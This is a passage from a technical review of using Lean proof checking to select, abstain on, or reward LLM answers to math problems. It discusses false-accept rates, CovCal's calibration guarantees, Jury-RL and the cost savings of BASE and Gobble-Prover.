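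| 0.31 | 0.07 | 6.0 | 78% | 46% |
| 0.31 | 0.01 | 44 | 96% | 86% |
| 0.145 | 0.07 | 2.3 | 57% | 24% |

With f at 0.01, a proof should overturn even a 7-to-1 vote. With the AMC rate, it barely overturns a 5-to-3 vote and would not overturn a 6-to-2 vote. If t equalled f, the factor would be 1 and a proof would carry no information.

The formula also suggests how to set the minimum vote count in Yao and colleagues' rule. With two answers and a factor of 6, the accepted answer should win if it has more than a seventh of the votes, which means at least two out of eight or five out of 32.

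By the same reasoning, when there are more than two answers, the factor multiplies only the accepted answer's votes. If Lean accepts only 2.4 in the hiker problem, its two votes count as 12, against five for 2.5 and one for 2, so 2.4 has a 67% chance of being right. If Lean accepts only 2, its single vote counts as six, which narrowly beats the five for 2.5. The formula can't recognise a false accept, because the factor reflects only how much a proof is worth on average.

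If Lean accepts both A and B, the factor is 1, and the vote decides between them. If a third answer, C, has more votes than either but no proof, a vote among the accepted answers would exclude it, whereas Bourigault and colleagues' default would return it. Their default seems safer, because two accepted answers mean that at least one translation is bad.

The factor of 6 also depends on the system having tried and failed to prove B. If it stopped after proving A and never tried B, the factor is only t/f, which is 4.4.

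### Where the assumptions fail

Vote shares give only a rough estimate of the prior odds. A 7-to-1 majority might be right more or less often than seven times out of eight, depending on the solver and the problem. Anyone who has problems with known answers could measure how often such majorities are right and use that figure instead.

Lean's success also isn't independent of the vote. A right answer tends to lose the vote on hard problems, where translators and provers do worst, so the average t is too high for the cases where the formula matters. Sometimes neither answer is right, which makes the accepted answer's chance of being correct lower than the formula gives.

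A small amount of evidence comes from real disagreements. In Bourigault and colleagues' main run on MATH-500, 10 of the 378 problems had an unresolved answer with more votes than any accepted one. The most common accepted answer was right on only one of the 10.

Lean-first selection would overturn the vote on all of these problems. The odds formula with a factor of 6 would keep the majority answer wherever its lead was large enough, as in the earlier triangle problem, where the right answer led the only accepted one by 28 votes to 1. A factor of 44 would have overturned even that vote, so a designer who underestimates the false-accept rate can end up with something close to Lean-first selection.

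### What Lean-first selection can gain

Lean-first selection returns the same answer as the vote unless Lean accepts a different one. If both answers are wrong, the change makes no difference to accuracy. The net gain in correct problems is therefore

$$\text{net gain} = \#(\text{vote wrong, accepted answer right}) - \#(\text{vote right, accepted answer wrong})$$

where # means "number of problems". A proof that confirms the winner of the vote adds nothing to accuracy, however reassuring it may be.

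Lean-first selection can do worse than majority voting. In Bourigault and colleagues' experiment, majority voting was right on 91.0% of problems and Lean-first selection on 89.1%, averaged over 20 random test sets. Across all 378 problems, that difference is about seven problems. The 10 disagreements can account for it, with one problem gained and about eight lost.

The first term can't exceed the number of problems where the right answer is among the candidates but loses the vote. Yao and colleagues use this to estimate the ideal gain as

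$$(\text{pass@}n - \text{vote accuracy}) \times p \times q$$

where p is the success rate of translation and q that of proof. With Qwen2-Math-7B as the solver on MATH-500, pass@8 was 87.0% and the vote scored 78.4%, so at most 43 of the 500 problems were available to gain. If p × q were 0.31, the estimate would be a gain of 2.7 points. Accuracy actually fell by 0.8 points, to 77.6%. The estimate leaves out false accepts, and it assumes that translation and proof succeed as often on these 43 problems as on easier ones.

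Yao and colleagues ran another experiment that gives a rough idea of how much false accepts lower the system's accuracy. They ran the system with a newer translator and prover, then used the answer key to remove every wrong answer that Lean had accepted. The table shows the gain on MATH-500 over the baseline without Lean, converted to problems out of 500.

| Solver | Solver judges the translations | QwQ-32B judges the translations | False accepts removed |
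|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +5 | +22 | +26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | +3 | +7 |

For Llama, replacing the solver with QwQ-32B, a stronger model, as the judge recovered most of the possible gain. For the stronger solver, even perfect removal of false accepts gained only seven problems, and the solver's own judgement was poor enough to cancel all of them. (Some of the shortfall may come from good proofs that the judge rejected.)

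### Why strong solvers gain little

Lin and colleagues tested the same rule on 630 problems with solvers of very different strength. With Qwen3.5-9B, whose vote was already 94.1% accurate, Lean accepted the right answer on roughly 270 to 290 problems, depending on the prover. Yet accuracy rose by only 0.2–0.6 points, or about one to four problems. Lin and colleagues explain that the solver already answered most of the proved problems consistently.

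Even a low false-accept rate matters at this scale. At the rate of about 1% in these experiments, about three of 280 accepted answers would be wrong, roughly as many as the whole net gain.

The weakest solver, Qwen3.5-0.8B, left much more room to improve on the vote. The vote was right on 52.9% of problems, while at least one of the eight samples was right on 66.7%. Lean-first selection raised accuracy to 55.6% with Kimina-Prover-Distill-1.7B and to 59.8% with Gobble-Prover-1.7B. The gain with Gobble-Prover may not come from selection alone, because this prover can propose numbers that the solver never gave.

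We can write the identity in terms of rates to see how the balance shifts. Let a be the accuracy of the vote and r the share of problems where the vote is wrong but the right answer is among the candidates. Let g be the chance that Lean rescues one of those problems, and h the chance that it spoils a problem the vote had right. Then

$$\text{net gain} = rg - ah$$

Take a weak solver with a = 0.53 and r = 0.14, and suppose that Lean rescues 30% of the available problems. The gain before losses is 4.2 points, so Lean-first selection comes out ahead as long as h is below 8%. For a strong solver, take a = 0.94 and r = 0.06, the largest value possible. The remaining problems are harder, so suppose that Lean rescues only 10% of them. The gain before losses is then 0.6 points, and h has to stay below 0.64%. (The values of g are invented.)

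One advantage of a strong solver is that its samples often all give the correct answer, so a system that only chooses among them cannot accept a wrong one.

### Using the verdict to train a solver

Chen and colleagues apply Lean to the winner of the vote during reinforcement learning, where the reward usually depends on an answer key. Their method, Jury-RL, replaces the key with a proof:

1. The solver writes eight solutions to a training problem, and the most common answer becomes the proposal.
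2. A translator writes up to eight Lean statements for that answer, and a judge model selects one that it considers faithful.
3. A prover makes up to 16 attempts.
4. If Lean accepts a proof, the solutions with the proposed answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
5. If not, a substitute called ResZero sets the rewards.

Training needs the substitute because it compares the eight solutions with one another. If they all got the same reward, the model would learn nothing from the problem. ResZero gives the unproved majority answer a small penalty and favours the more popular of the remaining answers, with the rewards adding up to zero.

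In Chen and colleagues' worked example, four solutions give one answer, three give a second and one gives a third. Neither of the first two answers has a proof. Each solution in the largest group gets a reward of −0.025, each in the group of three gets about +0.108, and the last one gets −0.225. The example uses a majority penalty ten times as strong as the one in the experiments. If the majority was right and the prover merely failed to prove its answer, these rewards push the solver towards a wrong answer.

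Lean accepted 88.0% of the right answers to the training problems, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. A language-model judge with 72 billion parameters accepted 96.1% of the right answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were right. Chen and colleagues prefer Lean because it accepts fewer wrong answers, and accepting a wrong answer rewards a mistake.

These rates also show what a stronger prover would change in the odds formula. At the start of one training run, the vote was right on 50.9% of problems, and Lean accepted the winning answer on 53.0%. Together with the rates above, these figures imply that Lean accepted about 17% of the wrong winners. That is more than twice Feng and Shi's average, even with the faithfulness judge. The system's many more attempts are probably the reason.

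Yet with t at 0.88 and f at 0.17, the factor rises from 6 to about 36. Most of the increase comes from the prover's failure to prove the rival answer, since (1 − f)/(1 − t) rises from 1.3 to about 7, while t/f rises only from 4.4 to about 5. If the prover nearly always proves right answers, a popular answer without a proof is probably wrong. The calculation assumes that the rates Chen and colleagues measured on winners of the vote also hold for less common answers.

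Repeated proof attempts increased the share of right answers that Lean accepted. With a single attempt, Lean accepted only about 30% of them, close to Feng and Shi's figure. The share of accepted answers that were right stayed near 85% however many attempts the prover had.

Jury-RL tries to prove only the most common answer, so it can miss a right answer that loses the vote. This happened on 7.6% of problems at the start of the run, peaked at 9.3% and fell to 5.4% by the end. When the majority answer was wrong, usually none of the eight samples was right. Trying to prove the two or three most common answers made no clear difference. Accuracy on 5,000 held-out problems levelled off at about 72% whether it tried one, two or three.

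Chen and colleagues trained three models with several kinds of reward and averaged the results over nine benchmarks, which include coding and general knowledge as well as maths.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |
| Jury-RL | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Majority answer | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Majority answer, whether or not Lean accepts it | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |

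Jury-RL roughly matched training with an answer key and beat majority rewards on all three models. But the last two rows make the comparison less secure. In the last row, the majority answer gets a reward of 1 whether or not Lean accepts it, so by the paper's definitions the reward is the same as in the row above. Chen and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority is harmful. Since identical rewards can't explain a seven-point difference, it must come from chance variation between training runs or from a difference in the set-up that the definitions leave out. Either could also account for much of Jury-RL's lead of 1 to 3 points over majority rewards.

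## When to trust a proof and when to abstain

A selection system can *abstain* from answering a question, which makes sense when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, for instance because a person can take over the unanswered questions. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) built image classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low, so that a user can set an acceptable error rate. They describe such a system by its *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers, and its *selective risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. Both matter because a system can keep its selective risk low by answering almost nothing.

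CovCal, from Bourigault and colleagues, returns a Lean-accepted answer only if it also has enough support among the solver's samples. Otherwise, it abstains or falls back on the vote.

### Measuring how much Lean has settled

Suppose a better solver answers the hiker problem 32 times, with these results. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Samples | Result in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 20 | Proved |
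| 2.5 | 7 | Type-checked, but no proof found |
| 2 | 3 | Rejected as ill-typed |
| 3 | 2 | No usable statement |

CovCal weights each answer class by its share of the samples and computes four quantities:

| Quantity | Definition | Hiker problem |
|---|---|---|
| Typed coverage | Total share of the classes with a type-checked statement, proved or not | 27/32 = 0.84 |
| Proved coverage | Total share of the classes with an accepted proof | 20/32 = 0.63 |
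| Unresolved rival mass | Share of the largest class without an accepted proof | 7/32 = 0.22 |
| Formal margin | Share of the most common accepted answer, minus the unresolved rival mass | 13/32 = 0.41 |

Typed and proved coverage are measured over the samples for a single problem, while Geifman and El-Yaniv's coverage is the share of all problems that a system answers.

If a bad translation had led Lean to accept only the answer 2, proved coverage would be 3/32, or 0.09. The largest unresolved class would be the answer 2.4, with 20 samples, so the margin would be 3/32 − 20/32 = −0.53. If Lean accepts nothing, CovCal sets the margin to minus infinity.

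### The acceptance rule

CovCal returns the most common accepted answer if typed coverage, proved coverage and the margin each reach a cutoff. With cutoffs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, it would answer 2.4 in the example. If the margin cutoff were 0.5 instead, it would abstain.

Bourigault and colleagues consider five values for each cutoff, which makes 125 combinations:

| Cutoff for | Values |
|---|---|
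| Typed coverage | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 |
| Proved coverage | 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 |
| Formal margin | −0.5, 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 |

The three measurements overlap. Every proved class is also type-checked, so typed coverage is never lower than proved coverage. The margin is never higher than proved coverage. A problem with a margin of 0.5 therefore passes any cutoff up to 0.5 on the other two. In Bourigault and colleagues' main run, a rule that used only the margin did exactly as well as the full rule.

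CovCal also abstains whenever Lean has accepted two different answers to the same problem. It translates each answer into a separate statement, whereas the two-answers test from Lin and colleagues puts both values into one. One of CovCal's two statements may therefore be a faithful version of the right answer, which CovCal discards along with the bad one. In the main run, Lean accepted at least one answer on 28% of problems, but a rule that answered whenever Lean accepted exactly one answer covered only 22%. Conflicts therefore seem to have removed about 22 of the 105 problems that had a proof.

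If there is no conflict and the margin is at least 0, the accepted answer has won the vote or tied for first place. CovCal can therefore never overturn a majority with four of the five margin cutoffs. In the original hiker example, where 2.5 led 2.4 by five samples to two, a proof of 2.4 would have a margin of −0.375, so CovCal would abstain with those cutoffs even though 2.4 is right.

The system decides when to trust the vote's winner, but it doesn't correct the vote in cases where Lean could have.

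### Where reliability drops

For the main run, Bourigault and colleagues started from MATH-500 and removed 122 problems that needed a diagram, asked for a proof, or had a reference answer that the software couldn't put into a standard form, leaving 378. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The general coding model then translated the four most common answers into Lean, and the fixed tactics tried to prove them.

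The table groups the problems by proved coverage and by margin. The last column, calculated from the paper's percentages, gives the number of problems where the most common accepted answer was right.

| Group | Problems | With an accepted answer | Accepted answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved coverage below 0.25 | 283 | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 4 (100%) |
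| 0.75 or more | 85 | 85 | 82 (96%) |
| Margin below 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| 0 to 0.25 | 5 | 5 | 2 (40%) |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| 0.5 or more | 85 | 85 | 83 (98%) |

Bourigault and colleagues call this drop a *coverage cliff*. The two ends clearly differ, even though the low groups are tiny. For 2 right answers out of 10, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, and even its upper end is far below 96%. But we can't tell from the data whether reliability drops suddenly or gradually, because only 10 problems lie between the two ends on either measure.

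It is also unclear how much of the pattern comes from Lean. When Lean accepts only one answer, proved coverage is that answer's share of the vote. The most reliable group is therefore mostly problems where at least three quarters of the samples agreed, and such answers are usually right anyway. The low groups contain rare answers that got a proof, such as the answer 16, which Lean accepted in the triangle problem. CovCal rejected it because its margin was −0.84. A fair test of what the proof adds would compare proved and unproved answers with the same share of the vote.

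### Why an unresolved rival rules out certainty

Suppose Lean has accepted answer A. Some samples gave B, and Lean has neither proved B, nor disproved it, nor shown that it equals A. Bourigault and colleagues argue that nothing in Lean's log can then guarantee that A is right, because two situations would produce the same log:

- A is right and its statement is faithful. B has no proof because it is false.
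- B is right. A has a proof only because of a mistranslation, and B has none because the translator or the prover failed.

A rule that uses only the log and returns A in the first situation will also return A in the second, where A is wrong. To do better, a system has to settle B, rely on the assumption that B is wrong, use information from outside the log, or abstain. Bourigault and colleagues add that this claim is about what one can certify and doesn't imply that unresolved answers are usually right.

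The argument depends on the possibility of a mistranslation. If someone had confirmed that A's statement was a faithful translation and that the problem had only one answer, A's proof would establish that A was correct, whatever B's status. An answer with no rival could still be wrong, since all 32 samples might give the same wrong answer and a bad translation might let Lean accept it. A popular rival adds evidence from the solver that something may have gone wrong.

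CovCal uses outside information, namely problems with known answers. These can show how often a given rule is wrong, but not whether it is right in an individual case.

### A guarantee about the error rate

Bourigault and colleagues want to be 95% confident that at most 15% of CovCal's answers are wrong. They set aside 151 of the 378 problems for *calibration*. They apply a rule to these problems, check its answers against the key, and count the m problems it answered and the k answers that were wrong.

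The observed error rate, k/m, isn't enough, because a bad rule can get lucky on a few problems. They therefore use the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, the error rate b that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors in m answers if the true error rate is b. With δ = 0.05, any true rate above b would produce k or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. The rule passes if b is at most 15%.

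With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)^m = δ, so the number of answers needed for a target rate ε is

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

For ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.05 this is 18.4, so 19 right answers in a row are enough. A rule that is wrong 15% of the time would get 19 right in a row with probability 0.85¹⁹, or about 4.6%.

This holds only for a rule chosen before anyone looks at the calibration results. If we try 125 combinations of cutoffs and keep the best, one of them may pass by luck. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% among them, which leaves 0.04% for each. The formula then gives 48.1, so the rule needs 49 answers without an error. Errors push the requirement up quickly:

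| Wrong answers | Answers needed, one rule chosen in advance | Answers needed, best of 125 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 49 |
| 1 | 30 | 64 |
| 2 | 40 | 77 |

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, uses the term *certification floor* for the number of answers needed when none are wrong. CovCal's main run could not reach it because only about 22% of problems, or about 33 of the 151 calibration problems, had an accepted answer and no conflict. On one split of the data, the loosest rule that met a 30% target answered 35 problems and got one wrong, which gave a corrected bound of 25.7%. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 13%, low enough to meet the 15% target.

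Bourigault and colleagues therefore also use a procedure that avoids the correction:

1. On 76 separate development problems, find the combinations of cutoffs with an observed error rate of at most 15%, and choose the one that answers the most problems.
2. Apply that combination, and no other, to the 151 calibration problems.
3. Issue a certificate if the Clopper–Pearson bound is at most 15%. Otherwise, abstain on everything.

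The calibration problems now test only one rule, so that test can use the full 5%. The drawback is that the development problems can't count towards the certificate.

Balaji describes another way to avoid dividing the 5%, which is to fix an order of cutoffs in advance, from strict to loose, and test each at the full 5% until one fails. The last cutoff that passed is the result. The procedure can certify a bad cutoff only if it passes the first bad one in the order, which happens at most 5% of the time. The first cutoff tested has to be loose enough to reach the certification floor, or the procedure will stop at once. Balaji tested this on grade-school problems with seven open models and signals such as the models' own word probabilities. With a target error rate a quarter below each model's usual one, the average share of problems answered rose from 5% to 16%. The method would suit CovCal,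 which relies almost entirely on its margin, because cutoffs on the margin are easy to put in order.

### Which translators made a certificate possible

Bourigault and colleagues randomly split the same 378 problems into development, calibration and test sets 20 times, and did the same with two other translators. The table shows how many of the 20 splits produced a certificate.

| Translator | Problems with an accepted answer | Best of 125 rules | Rule chosen on development problems |
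|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 79% | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 64% | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The number of proofs explains the order, including why the larger Goedel model did worse than the smaller one. With the 8-billion-parameter model, CovCal answered about 48% of the test problems, and 98% of those answers were correct. Feng and Shi also found few proofs with one attempt per statement, and judged them too rare to be a practical way of selecting answers.

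With the general coding model, CovCal answered only 21% of the test problems on the 12 splits that produced a certificate, and 93% of those answers were right. That is about 32 problems per test set, too few to confirm the target independently. The bound computed from the test problems averaged 19%, above the target. The 20 splits also reuse the same samples and translations, so they don't show how the results would vary if the solver and translator ran again.

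More proofs make a certificate easier to get, even if the proofs are irrelevant, because calibration counts wrong answers and treats a right answer with an irrelevant proof as a success. If a translator wrote "4005 = 4005" for the most common answer to every problem and nothing for the others, Lean would accept every statement, no answers would conflict, and the margin would equal the winner's lead in the vote. CovCal could then get its certificate from the vote alone. The real translators aren't that bad, but the audit of the coding model's proofs found that fewer than half were faithful. The smaller Goedel model's output also contained many conflicts. Its 493 accepted answers belong to about 299 problems, with at most four per problem, so at least 65 problems had more than one accepted answer.

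### What the guarantee leaves out

The certificate applies to an average, so it doesn't guarantee any single answer. It doesn't cover answers from a fallback vote. It holds only for the exact system that was calibrated, so a new prover or a different number of samples would require a new certificate.

There is a less obvious gap as well. The 5% is the chance, over all possible calibration sets, that the procedure certifies a rule with too high an error rate. Calibration sets that produce no certificate count as successes. A user sees only the certificates that the procedure issues, and Balaji shows that the chance of a bad one among these can be as high as

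$$\frac{\delta}{P(\text{a certificate is issued})}$$

If a procedure issues certificates 60% of the time, as CovCal did with the coding model, the formula limits the share of certificates that are wrong to about 8%. If it issues them 5% of the time or less, the formula gives no protection. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure issued a certificate in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. Most of the rules that exceeded the target did so only slightly, typically by 4–12% of its value.

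New problems also have to resemble the calibration problems. Balaji calibrated several signals on grade-school maths and applied them to science, common-sense and logic questions. The answers missed the target error rate in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task had a higher error rate than the target, and met it in all 27 cases where the task was easier.

Bourigault and colleagues recalibrated for harder problems, with a stricter target of 10%, and CovCal abstained on everything. This was nearly inevitable on the 199 hardest MATH-500 problems. A 10% target requires at least 29 answers without an error, but only about 23% of the 80 calibration problems, roughly 18, had a usable accepted answer. The same thing happened on 164 problems from the AMC and AIME competitions, where only 11% of the test problems had a usable accepted answer.

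### Abstaining on the vote alone

Bourigault and colleagues also tested a much simpler system that ignores Lean and abstains when the samples disagree too much. The table gives averages over the 20 splits with the coding model as the translator, except in the CovCal row, which covers only the 12 splits with a certificate.

| Rule | Problems answered | Right, out of those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, never abstain | 100% | 91.0% |
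| Majority vote, abstain when agreement is low | 89.4% | 96.9% |
| Accepted answer, abstain if there is none or a conflict | 22.0% | 87.7% |
| CovCal | 20.9% | 93.2% |

Using the vote to decide when to abstain was more accurate than CovCal and answered more than four times as many problems. Bourigault and colleagues concede in their abstract that the vote offers the better trade-off between answering more problems and making fewer errors. They present CovCal's contribution as an account of when a partial set of Lean results can support an auditable decision.

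These figures also allow a rough version of the missing comparison between proved and unproved answers. Applied to all 378 problems, the vote-based rule would answer about 338 and get about 327 right. These presumably include the 85 problems with a margin of at least 0.5, of which 83 were answered correctly. Nearly all of the other 253 or so problems had no proof, and about 97% of the answers to them were right, compared with 98% in the proved group. So on this benchmark, a proof added little to what a clear vote already showed.

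Even the 15% target is easy to meet without Lean. Balaji points out that a target means little unless it is below the error rate of a system that answers everything. Here, the plain vote was wrong only 9% of the time. The bound on its error rate, computed from the test problems, averaged 13.8%, so the vote met the target without abstaining. For the vote-based abstention rule, the bound was 6.8%. CovCal with the smaller Goedel model reached a similar median, 6.2%, on the calibration problems, but answered only about half the problems.

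The vote may be a poorer guide elsewhere. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, using AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in every comparison, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. For the largest model, GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of the science results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Lean could in principle catch some errors of this kind in mathematics, but CovCal can't, because it abstains whenever the proof and a clear majority disagree.

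One could also ask different models instead of sampling one model repeatedly. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from different developers solve each problem once and used the share that agreed as a measure of confidence. On MATH-500, their most common answer was right 95.6% of the time, without any abstention. These models are much stronger than CovCal's solver, so the result isn't directly comparable with CovCal's. Liu's explanation is that separately trained models tend to make different mistakes, whereas one model repeats its own. The method worked less well outside mathematics. All the models gave the same wrong answer for 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, but for 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

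## The cost of checking many candidates, and how to cut it

Once the solver has written its solutions, a majority vote takes almost no further computation. A Lean check needs a translation, at least one proof attempt and several Lean runs for every candidate, so the computation grows with the number of different answers. Two systems reduce this work by sharing it between candidates. BASE translates most problems only once or twice, and Gobble-Prover tries to prove all the candidates in one attempt.

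### Counting the calls

Suppose a problem has K candidates and the prover may make m attempts at each. The plain pipeline then needs up to K translations and K × m proof attempts, plus one Lean run to type-check each translation and one to check each proof. With eight candidates and eight attempts each, that is up to 8 translations, 64 proof attempts and 72 Lean runs for one question. The hiker's eight samples contain only three different values, so grouping equal answers first cuts the totals to 3 translations, 24 proof attempts and 27 Lean runs.

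CovCal doesn't call a prover model, but it can make 32 translator calls per problem, because it translates each of four answers four times and may repair each translation once. With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B as the translator, Bourigault and colleagues needed about 5.5 hours on one H100 GPU for 378 problems, or about 52 seconds per problem, not counting the time to sample the solutions.

Yao and colleagues reported that, in the first version of FANS, the language models took about one hour on a single A6000 GPU and checking the proofs in Lean took about ten hours on a 100-core machine. For a later version they switched to Kimina Lean Server, which they say reduced the checking time significantly.

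Proof checking is still slow on newer systems. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained a prover with 64 copies of Lean running in parallel. Checking 1,024 proofs took about 420 seconds, or 40% of each training step. If all the copies were busy throughout, each proof took one copy about 26 seconds on average.

### Faster Lean runs

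Part of that time is spent loading Mathlib, which a fresh copy of Lean must do before it can check anything. A typical competition proof then takes less than a second to check. *AXLE* is a cloud service for running Lean. In a comparison on 5,000 such proofs in *AXLE* (2026), starting Lean afresh for each one was about half as fast as using a server that keeps Mathlib loaded.

Putting several proofs in one file also avoids repeated loading. *VERITAS* (2026), a proof-search system, writes each candidate proof as a separate theorem with its own name and runs Lean once on the whole file. Lean's messages include line numbers, so the program can identify which proofs failed. The same method would work for the hiker's three statements. It saves loading time, but Lean still has to check every proof.

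A shorter time limit also saves time, but it discards valid proofs. When Milikic and colleagues rechecked proofs that had timed out, 58% of those that Lean finished checking were valid.

They also trained language models to predict Lean's verdict without running Lean. The main version agreed with Lean on 87.8% of 68,932 proofs and was 4.2 times as fast as the 64 copies. A selection system could use the predictions to decide which proofs to check first. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, checking only the top-ranked attempt in each group found a valid proof in 57.2% of the groups that had one, compared with 47.9% when checking one at random. But a system that accepted the predictions without running Lean would again be relying on a learned score, much as it would with a reward model.

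### BASE: translate once, then edit

The Lean statements for different answers to a problem are usually almost identical. BASE, the system from Feng and Shi, takes advantage of this:

1. In a single response, the solver lists eight different answers, starting with the one it is most confident about.
2. The autoformalizer translates the problem with the first answer. If Lean rejects the statement, it tries the second answer, and so on. The first statement that type-checks becomes the *base*.
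3. A program searches the base for its answer, ignoring comments and anything outside the theorem's statement. If the answer appears once, the program replaces it with each of the other answers in turn. If it appears several times, a language model picks the right place.
4. If this doesn't work because Lean writes the answer differently, a model called LeanScribe finds the relevant expression and works out how to rewrite the other answers.
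5. Lean type-checks the edited statements, and BASE returns the highest-ranked answer that passes. If none passes, it returns the first answer on the list.

One of Feng and Shi's examples asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), which is 3√13. The base is:

```lean
theorem ex :
    Real.sqrt ((2 + 4) ^ 2 + (-6 - 3) ^ 2)
      = 3 * Real.sqrt 13
```

The solver wrote its answer in LaTeX, as `3\sqrt{13}`, and that text doesn't appear anywhere in the statement. LeanScribe identifies `3 * Real.sqrt 13` as the part to replace and writes a short Python function:

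```python
def fill_answer(a):
    m = re.match(r'(\d+)\\sqrt\{(\d+)\}', a)
    return f'{m[1]} * Real.sqrt {m[2]}'
```

The function picks out the two numbers and writes them in Lean's notation. For the candidate 2√13 it returns `2 * Real.sqrt 13`, which the program puts in place of the original answer. LeanScribe runs at most once per problem because the same function handles all the other candidates. But the function only works for answers of the same form, so it would fail on √85, which has no number in front of the root. BASE would then have no statement for that candidate.

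The right place to edit can be hard to find even when the answer appears word for word. If the hiker's base used the candidate 2, its claim would be `2 * d / (d / 2 + d / 3) = 2`, which contains three 2s. If the model replaced the middle one with 12/5, the statement would still type-check, but it would describe a hiker who walks uphill at 2.4 km/h.

Feng and Shi trained LeanScribe, which is based on Qwen3-8B, on about 3,800 examples. They generated most of these with earlier versions of the model and kept the ones whose edited statements type-checked, although an edit in the wrong place can also type-check.

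LeanScribe gets many more statements to type-check. With Gemini 3 Pro as the solver, 83–94% of candidates had a type-checked statement, depending on the benchmark, compared with 60–86% using only the simple replacement in step 3.

### Fewer translations and higher accuracy

BASE needed an average of 1.2 to 1.7 translations per problem instead of eight, about a fivefold reduction. This count leaves out calls to LeanScribe, which is slightly larger than the 7-billion-parameter translator. If a LeanScribe call took as much compute as a translation and every problem needed one, the reduction would be 3- to 3.6-fold. Feng and Shi count calls and don't report running times.

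BASE was also more accurate than separate translation in all 12 combinations of benchmark and solver. Each cell gives the accuracy with separate translation, then with BASE.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 70.2% → 79.4% | 45.7% → 51.2% | 58.7% → 67.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.7% → 53.4% | 31.6% → 39.7% | 42.8% → 53.2% |
| AMC 2022–2023 | 73.5% → 86.7% | 37.8% → 46.8% | 67.5% → 85.0% |
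| AIME 2024 | 40.0% → 63.3% | 20.0% → 20.7% | 44.8% → 60.7% |

The smallest gain, on AIME 2024, is probably not real. A score of 20.0% is 6 problems out of 30 and 20.7% is 6 out of 29, so both methods seem to have solved six problems, with one problem missing from BASE's total.

The other gains are too consistent to be chance, but they don't show that Lean is good at identifying correct answers. Both methods select by type-checking alone, which doesn't test whether an answer is correct. For example, 5/2 type-checks as easily as 12/5.

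Both methods start by translating the solver's first choice in the same way. If the resulting statement type-checks, both return that choice, and the other seven candidates make no difference. The methods can differ only when this first translation fails. Separate translation then moves on to a lower-ranked answer, even if the failure was trivial, such as a missing theorem name. BASE retries the first choice by inserting it into a statement that worked for a different answer. BASE is more accurate largely because it returns to the solver's first choice more often.

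With Gemini on MATH-500, the average number of translations per problem was 1.23. Each problem where the first translation failed needed at least one more, so the first translation type-checked on at least 77% of problems. On most of the rest, BASE probably returned the first choice as well, since most edited statements type-check.

The obvious baseline is to return the solver's first choice without using Lean. Feng and Shi don't report its accuracy in the main text or the appendices. They also don't report a plain majority vote, which wasn't possible in their main experiments because the solver listed eight different answers in one response.

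The published figures don't show whether BASE would beat the solver's first choice. BASE improves on that choice only when it is wrong, its statement fails to type-check, and the next answer that passes is right. This could happen if the solver ranked a pair of numbers first on a problem that asks for a single number. BASE can also reject a right first choice, but this must be rare, since 98.7% of the listed right answers type-checked on MATH-500 with Gemini.

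Feng and Shi also tried using a randomly chosen type-checked statement as the base instead of the first one. Accuracy on the three harder benchmarks combined was 45.6%, compared with 47.1% with the first base and 39.3% with separate translation. They conclude that the benefit comes from sharing a statement rather than from finding a particularly good one. This fits the explanation above, because almost any working base gives the first choice another chance.

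Their results with a prover are better evidence for sharing a statement, because a proof depends on whether the statement is true. Selecting by proof was more accurate with BASE in 11 of the 12 combinations, by 1.3 to 5.0 points. On MATH-500 with Gemini, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 31.4%. The exception was AIME 2024, where it fell from 10.7% to 3.6%, a difference of only two problems.

Using a shared statement also makes the comparison between candidates fairer. In the earlier triangle problem, only the wrong answer benefited from the trivial statement 16 = 16. If the statements for both answers had come from the same base, a translation error would have affected both. But a single bad translation can then make the check unreliable for every candidate.

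### Gobble-Prover: one proof attempt for all candidates

BASE leaves the proving cost as it was, since a prover still has to try each candidate separately. Lin and colleagues start from a shared statement like BASE's and share the proof attempt too:

1. They replace the answer in the type-checked statement with a placeholder.
2. Gobble-Prover receives this template and a list of all the candidates. If every candidate is an integer or a finite decimal, it may also propose a new number.
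3. It writes a single proof, along with a short list of the values for which it expects the proof to work.
4. A program inserts the listed values into the template, attaches the same proof to each, and runs Lean.

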